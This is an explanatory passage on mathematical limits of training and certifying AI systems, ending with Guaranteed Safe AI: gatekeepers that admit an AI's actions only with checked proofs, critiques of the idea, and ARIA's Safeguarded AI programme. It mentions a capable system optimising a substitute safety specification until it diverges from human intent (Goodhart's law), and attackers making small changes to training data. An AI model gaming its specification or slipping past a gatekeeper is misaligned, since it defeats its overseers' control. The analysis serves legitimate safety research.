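The stopping test is very cautious. For d = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the margins are 0.00005, 1 and 0.95, and the algorithm stops in round 17, after reading 68 binary digits. Eleven digits would have been enough to tell the two coefficients apart, and double precision provides only 53. The algorithm also returns an upper bound of about 3 × 10²⁰ on the condition number, whose true value is 2,000.

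If the condition number is infinite, as it is for d = 0, the algorithm runs forever. If a class of inputs contains one with an infinite condition number, together with all sufficiently similar inputs, then every algorithm either gives a wrong answer or fails to stop on some input in the class. In practice, a user can set a time limit and treat a timeout as "no answer". The program then always stops and never prints a wrong support, but the user cannot tell from a timeout whether more time would have helped.

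This route has an advantage over the nullspace property because nobody has to check the condition beforehand. The algorithm checks the data as it runs, and it stops only if the check succeeds.

### How often will it answer?

To predict whether the algorithm will stop before any data arrive, one needs assumptions about where the data come from. Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen (2023), in the second part of *When can you trust feature selection?*, derived the distribution of the condition number for random data with a single equation. For 1,000 features, their limit formulas give the following approximate medians:

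| Distribution of the coefficients | Median condition number |
|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3 |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.01 | 1,100 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 2,900 |

As the number of features N grows, the first value stays constant, the second grows like √(ln N) and the third grows like N. In the experiments, MATLAB's lasso command also did best on exponential data and worst on uniform data when N was large.

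In a more useful case, a sparse vector v with s non-zero weights produces the outputs, and the entries of A are independent standard normal numbers. If there are enough examples and λ is in a suitable range, the algorithm stops quickly and returns exactly the support of v, with a probability of failure of at most C₁N^(−C₂) for some positive constants C₁ and C₂. The proof builds on an earlier theorem about when Lasso identifies the right features at all, and needs only slightly stronger assumptions. In this setting, as at the noise-level threshold, the computation is reliable under nearly the same conditions that make its answer useful.

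However, the stated assumptions are demanding. Together they require more than 256 examples per relevant feature, more than nine times as many features as examples, and s > ln(N/2). The smallest qualifying problems have ten relevant features, over 2,560 examples and over 23,000 features. The theorem also leaves C₁ and C₂ unspecified, so it gives no numerical probability for any particular problem.

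A more general version allows noise and correlated features if the relevant features do not predict any irrelevant feature too well. Nobody can check this condition directly before solving the problem, because it depends on which features are relevant.

### Rounding the problem

Quantisation replaces real numbers with multiples of a fixed step. Programs can then read and compare all the numbers exactly, which removes the limitation that the impossibility proofs rely on. Boche and colleagues studied how quantisation affects classification and learning a network from its outputs.

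Classification becomes computable whenever the inputs come from a bounded region, because there are then finitely many inputs and a program can store the answers in a table. This guarantee is very weak. For images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, the table would have about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries, and the proof gives no method for finding the correct answers.

If a network with whole-number weights produced the training labels from whole-number inputs, an algorithm that knows the architecture can find weights that reproduce every label exactly. It could try every combination in turn, but even ten weights between −100 and 100 have about 10²³ combinations. The guarantee covers only the training examples. Boche and colleagues prove that every such network has some training set that determines its whole function, but an arbitrary training set may not do so.

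A more basic drawback, also present with double precision, is that the exact answer solves the rounded problem, whose minimiser may be far from that of the intended problem. In the two-weight problem, a smaller step only moves the difficulty to smaller values of d.

Boche and colleagues prove that for a non-computable function, no algorithm can check for all inputs whether rounding has changed the answer when the required accuracy is high enough. An example is the function that equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, with its input rounded to the nearest whole number. Inputs between −½ and ½ round to 0, so the computed value is 0. This is wrong if the input is positive, and no program can always decide whether it is.

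The Lasso algorithm performs a partial check of this kind. It rounds the data, solves the rounded problem exactly and tests whether the rounding could have mattered. This is possible because the algorithm is allowed to run forever when the test is inconclusive.

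## Can a trained model be certified as safe instead?

Even if no training method can guarantee a good result, a program might be able to check the result afterwards, depending on the property being checked. A program can often confirm that a solution's objective value is nearly optimal, but it can't always confirm that the solution is near a minimiser.

For a linear program, one extra number per constraint can prove that no solution does much better. In the two-weight problem,

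minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0,

take any number u with u ≤ 1 and (1 − d)u ≤ 1. Multiplying the constraint by u gives

u = u·x₁ + (1 − d)u·x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂,

so no allowed point has a sum below u. The difference between a proposed point's sum and u is the duality gap, and the point's objective value exceeds the minimum by at most that much.

This check works with inexact input. If query 20 returns 1 for the coefficient 1 − d, then |d| is at most about a millionth, and u = 0.999999 meets both conditions whatever the sign of d. The point (1, 0) satisfies the constraint for every d and its coordinates sum to 1, so its objective value is within a millionth of the minimum. The program still hasn't determined whether the minimiser is (1, 0) or a point near (0, 1).

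A neural network's training loss usually has no such dual problem, but the loss can't be negative, so a loss of 0.01 is at most 0.01 above the minimum.

### The exit-flag theorem

A solver's exit flag is 1 on inputs where the solver produces K correct digits, and 0 otherwise. MATLAB's linprog reported success even when it returned the wrong corner, which led Bastounis and colleagues to ask whether any program could compute this flag correctly.

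It has been proved that no algorithm can, in general, compute a solver's exit flag, which indicates whether the solver's answer is correct. For linear programming, basis pursuit and both forms of Lasso, and for every K, there is a class of well-conditioned inputs on which this is impossible for every solver whose answers are always very close to a minimiser of some problem in the class. This condition excludes solvers whose mistakes are obvious. The checking algorithm fails even if an oracle gives it a point within ω of a true minimiser, where ω is smaller than 10⁻ᴷ and can be arbitrarily small.

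The two-weight problem shows why a correct solution doesn't help. Suppose d may be zero or a tiny number of either sign, and a solver always prints (1, 0). This answer is right if d is zero or positive and wrong if d is negative. At d = 0, every point of the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a minimiser, so the oracle may supply (0, 1). At d = −2⁻ᵏ, the only minimiser is very close to (0, 1), so the oracle may supply (0, 1) again. If k is large enough, the checker also reads 1 for the coefficient every time in both cases. It must therefore print the same flag for both inputs, although the solver is wrong only at d = −2⁻ᵏ.

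The same argument applies to every other plausible solver. Its answer at d = 0 is correct because it lies close to the segment, but it is far from at least one corner, so the same answer is wrong for some tiny d.

The exit flag is also strictly harder to compute than the solution. If a program could obtain the flag for the solver that always prints (1, 0), it could solve the problem. A flag of 1 would mean that (1, 0) is correct. A flag of 0 would mean that d is negative, so the program could compute the minimiser (0, 1/(1 − d)) from the digits of d. The oracle argument shows that access to the solution, however, is not enough to compute the flag.

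A randomised checker can't succeed with probability above ½ on every input. Every run that correctly prints 1 at d = 0 also prints 1 for a tiny negative d, where the flag should be 0, so the success probabilities on these two inputs add up to at most about 1. The limit stays at ½ even if the checker is allowed to run forever, whereas a solver allowed to do so can reach 2/3.

Bastounis and colleagues suggest reading the theorem as a limitation on proof checkers. The limitation applies to programs that must judge a numerical answer from inexact data, but not to a program such as Lean, which checks a finite text it can read exactly.

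A checker that is allowed to give no answer also avoids the contradiction. In the example, it can read digits until the sign of d is clear and then give the correct flag, but it never answers when d = 0. The Lasso algorithm that tests whether rounding could have changed the selected features works this way.

### Error bars for a trained network

A user might want error bars instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Luis Oala and colleagues proposed interval neural networks for reconstructing an image x from measurements y = Ax. They train a lower and an upper network alongside the trained network Φ, and the outputs of these two networks enclose Φ's output in every pixel. The training objective penalises true images that fall outside the interval and also penalises the interval's width, with weight β. A wide interval is meant to indicate that Φ's output is uncertain at that pixel.

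No algorithm can compute the best such pair for all training data. Suppose that some change to the image leaves its measurements unchanged, which always happens when there are fewer measurements than pixels. Then for any κ below 1/8 and any small enough β, there are classes of training sets, with images of length below 1, on which no algorithm can get within κ/2 of an optimal pair. Randomised algorithms can't do so with probability above ½. This holds even if the algorithm receives, as inexact input, a network Φ that is already optimal for the training data.

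A pair of two-pixel images shows how this happens. If the scanner measures only the sum of the pixels, (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) both give 0.4, and the best interval for that measurement runs from about 0.1 to about 0.3 in each pixel. If the second image is (0.1, 0.3 + 2⁻ᵏ) instead, its measurement is slightly different, so a network can distinguish the two images and the best interval for each shrinks to a single point. A program that has read too few digits can't tell which case it has been given.

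As a result, the program may report no uncertainty when two different images match the measurement, or a large uncertainty when only one does. It cannot determine which error it has made. An attacker could also exploit the jump by making imperceptible changes to the training data.

But the theorem concerns the *narrowest* suitable intervals. In the example, a program that always reports the range from 0.1 to slightly above 0.3 is never wrong, though its range is wider than necessary when the two measurements differ. Real measurements contain noise, so a difference in the hundredth digit can't be used to determine which image was in the scanner, and the wider range is arguably the better answer in both cases.

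### Accurate, tested and still unstable

A common way to certify a classifier is to test it on examples it hasn't seen. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* proves that a classifier can pass such a test perfectly and still be unstable, meaning a tiny change to an input can make it give a wrong answer.

The theorem fixes the architecture of a ReLU network first, with N₁, …, N_{L−1} neurons in its hidden layers, and then considers r training examples and s test examples. For certain classification tasks and data sources, the following holds with probability above 1 − p if

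r + s ≥ C·max{p⁻³, [q·(N₁ + 1)⋯(N_{L−1} + 1)]^(3/2)},

where C is a constant:

- Some network with this architecture classifies every training and test example correctly.
- Every network with this architecture gives wrong outputs arbitrarily close to at least q of the examples. A single small change, to at most two input coordinates, does this for all q.
- A network with a different architecture classifies all the examples correctly, along with everything in a small region around each.

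In a simplified task, suppose the class alternates between 0 and 1 in many stripes along the first coordinate. In the data, the second coordinate also happens to be 0 for class 0 and a tiny positive number for class 1. A small network can classify every example correctly by reading only the second coordinate, but a tiny change to that coordinate then flips its answer. A stable network has to use the first coordinate and change its answer from stripe to stripe. Along a line, a ReLU network's output has at most (N₁ + 1)⋯(N_{L−1} + 1) straight pieces, so a fixed architecture eventually has too few pieces as the data reveal more stripes.

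The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption of a fixed architecture. No algorithm can find a stable network here because the chosen architecture doesn't contain one. For the same reason, adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered inputs, can't help unless the network is allowed to grow. With the barriers due to inexact input, by contrast, the architecture contains the desired network, but a program can't determine which one it is.

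The paper concludes that standard deep learning offers no remedy, because standard methods fix the architecture. In practice, however, people choose a network's size with the data in mind, and the theorem applies to deep networks only when there is an enormous amount of data. For q = 10 and one hidden layer of 99 neurons, it requires about 32,000 examples, multiplied by the unknown constant C. With ten such layers, the 32,000 becomes about 3 × 10³¹. The theorem shows that a perfect score on a large test set doesn't guarantee that a model is stable, but it doesn't explain why networks with more parameters than training examples are unstable.

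### Checking a finished network

Unlike training, certification avoids the barrier due to inexact input, because a finished network is defined by its stored numbers, which a program can read exactly. For a ReLU network with rational weights and inputs from a bounded region, a program can decide whether any input pushes the output above a given limit, in the worst case by checking every region on which the network is linear.

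The remaining barrier is computing time. Deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general, but the usual proof needs one neuron per layer for each variable of a 3SAT formula, so it leaves open whether narrow networks are easier to check. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons in each hidden layer, if the number of layers can grow.

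The proof encodes a true-or-false assignment as a single number. Each variable becomes a base-4 digit, 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, or 0.453125 in decimal. Successive layers extract one digit at a time and count the clauses that the assignment satisfies. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it can't jump between values. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, and the output can change gradually within that gap. Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work because the first digit changes at ½ with no gap.

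The network must also reject inputs that encode no assignment. To do this, Bournez and colleagues repeat a two-neuron block whose output is zero only near the 2ⁿ valid numbers, which form a fractal pattern. If inputs are restricted to these valid numbers, the problem is NP-complete with three neurons per layer. With one neuron per layer it is easy, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, so checking its values at 0 and 1 is enough. For arbitrary inputs, the problem remains open with two or three neurons per layer. For valid inputs, it remains open with two.

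At width 4, even estimating the lowest output to within a certain constant is NP-hard. This follows from the hardness of approximating MAX-3SAT.

Proving a network unsafe is easier than proving it safe, because a single input that makes it violate its limit is enough, and anyone can check that input quickly. Deciding whether a network stays within its limit on *every* input is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some safe networks have no short proof of their safety in any proof system. But the hard cases are networks that encode logical formulas, so the result doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary data are equally hard to check.

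### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

The Consistent Reasoning Paradox, a theorem from 2024, extends the exit-flag results to AI systems that receive questions as text. It covers linear programming, basis pursuit and Lasso problems whose data are fractions, but a question may describe a fraction by a program that computes its digits. An AI that always answers, and answers equivalent descriptions of a problem equally well, must be wrong by more than 0.1 on infinitely many descriptions.

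The two-weight problem again gives a short proof. Given a program P, let d = 0 if P never stops. If P stops after n steps, let d = 2⁻ⁿ if it printed 1 and d = −2⁻ⁿ if it printed 0. For any k, running P for k steps determines d to within 2⁻ᵏ.

Now let P be a program that runs the AI on the problem whose d is defined by P itself. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) If the AI's answer is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 1), P prints 0. This makes d negative, so the right answer is near (0, 1). Otherwise P prints 1, and the right answer is (1, 0). The AI is wrong either way, although it may solve the same problem correctly when d is given as a plain fraction.

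The theorem has further parts:

- No program that always halts can detect all such wrong answers, even if it receives the true solution.
- An AI can be right on one chosen description of every problem in a class and still be unable to give a valid proof of one of its answers.
- An AI that may say "I don't know" can avoid all wrong answers. If it gets more and more time, it eventually answers every question in the class that has only one solution. But no AI can settle in a single attempt which questions it should decline for good.

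The paradox disappears if questions may give numbers only as decimals, fractions or sums of these, because a program can then convert each description into an exact fraction and solve the problem correctly every time. Rephrasing a question therefore causes the paradox only when the new description can contain arbitrary computations, whose outcome no general method can predict.

In the theorem, "AI" means any Turing machine, and "hallucination" means any wrong answer that would be right for some other question in the class. An ordinary equation solver therefore counts as an AI, and its wrong answers can count as hallucinations. The theorem rules out a system that answers every question and is never wrong, but it allows systems that decline to answer. It doesn't estimate how often a chatbot errs on everyday questions.

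### A proof relative to a model of the world

Some researchers want to make proofs the basis for deploying powerful AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
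- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that tests can't replace this, because testers may miss serious failures and the world may change after the test. In their example of a simple statistical guarantee, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test about 37 per cent of the time. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) likewise notes that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events.

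A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, that is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000.

The verifier can check the AI's proposed solutions instead of analysing the network's weights. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, favours a gatekeeper, a small program between the AI and the world. The AI must submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is correct. This leaves the difficult search to the AI, since checking a proof is much easier.

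This arrangement is compatible with the exit-flag theorem, which rules out a program that gives the right verdict in every case. A gatekeeper may reject a safe action because the AI found no proof. How much usefulness would be lost this way depends on how often safe actions have proofs that an AI can find.

### Critics and a change of plan

Much of the criticism concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the proposal goes far beyond the models that structural engineers use for bridges and buildings. On this view, nobody should expect a provably safe DNA synthesiser, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole body at the molecular level.

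Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model has to be sound but not exact. A model that only puts an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests testing whether any viral protein could help the virus through the membrane of a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone. The test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

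Ammann also responds to the concern that proofs will cover only short periods. An advanced controller can run a system as long as a verifier keeps confirming that, after two more steps under that controller, a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. If the verifier cannot confirm this, the backup takes over. Each proof then covers only a short period, but the backup needs its own guarantee.

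Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape and declined to become a co-author, called it "vaporware". He objected that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are needed, but cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible. Ammann partly agrees, saying that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitoring a system after deployment would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is weaker, since the proof depends on a world model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

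The main research programme, Safeguarded AI, has since changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it in 2024 under David Dalrymple, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that funding a separate team to develop specialised ones no longer made sense. The programme would instead build better verification tools for the general models to use. A firewall with a proof of correctness was the leading candidate for a demonstration.

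By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, as explained in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It mostly seeks to verify what AI systems produce, such as software, hardware designs and control systems, and focuses much less on verifying the behaviour of a general-purpose model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends similar targets, including proofs that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, though it adds that such proofs can't eliminate all risks.

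### One proof or a universal certificate

No fixed method can certify every safe program, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states. An argument in the style of Turing shows why. For any program Q, we can build a new program that runs Q and then does something forbidden if Q stops. The new program is safe exactly when Q runs forever. If a method could certify every safe program and never an unsafe one, we could run Q while searching for a certificate for the new program. Either Q would stop or we would find the certificate, so we would always learn whether Q stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

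*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes a related limit to a mismatch between what a verifier's formal system can describe and how much information a single case contains. More computing power doesn't remove this limit either.

For each verifier they cover, these theorems show that there is a safe case it misses. They don't show that a particular property of a particular model has no proof. The halting argument also needs programs that can run without limit, so it applies to an AI agent that writes and runs code indefinitely but not to a single pass through a ReLU network, where a program can answer every bounded question of this kind.

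Individual proofs have succeeded for large systems. Engineers have verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and the American HACMS programme showed that verified software can withstand serious attacks. Similarly, the 50,000 linear programs in the proof of Kepler's conjecture were not difficult, even though the general question is undecidable. But people designed these programs and problems with verification in mind, and nobody designs the weights of a language model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

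### Proving the wrong thing

A certificate can also fail although every calculation behind it is correct, because the specification doesn't express what people meant by "safe".

| Property | Exact statement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A solver's answer has K correct digits | Available | Impossible over some classes of inexact input |
| A stored ReLU network's output stays below a limit for all inputs from 0 to 1 | Available | Always possible, but coNP-complete from width 4 |
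| A DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list | Available once experts have agreed on the list | Easy in software, harder for a machine that someone can tamper with |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | None that people agree on | A proof would cover only a substitute |

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why "harmful" is difficult to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may match human judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They cite this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as a reason that a powerful system needs a highly accurate specification.

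Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the problem. Even an infinite amount of most kinds of data would fit many different accounts of what people want, much as a linear system with more unknowns than equations can have many exact solutions. Computing all of these accounts exactly would still not show which one people meant.

Faster computers and better theorem provers help far more with the middle rows of the table than with the last row. AI can propose specifications and search for cases they don't cover, but people still have to judge whether a surprising case counts as harm. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme is funding tools that help people examine both.
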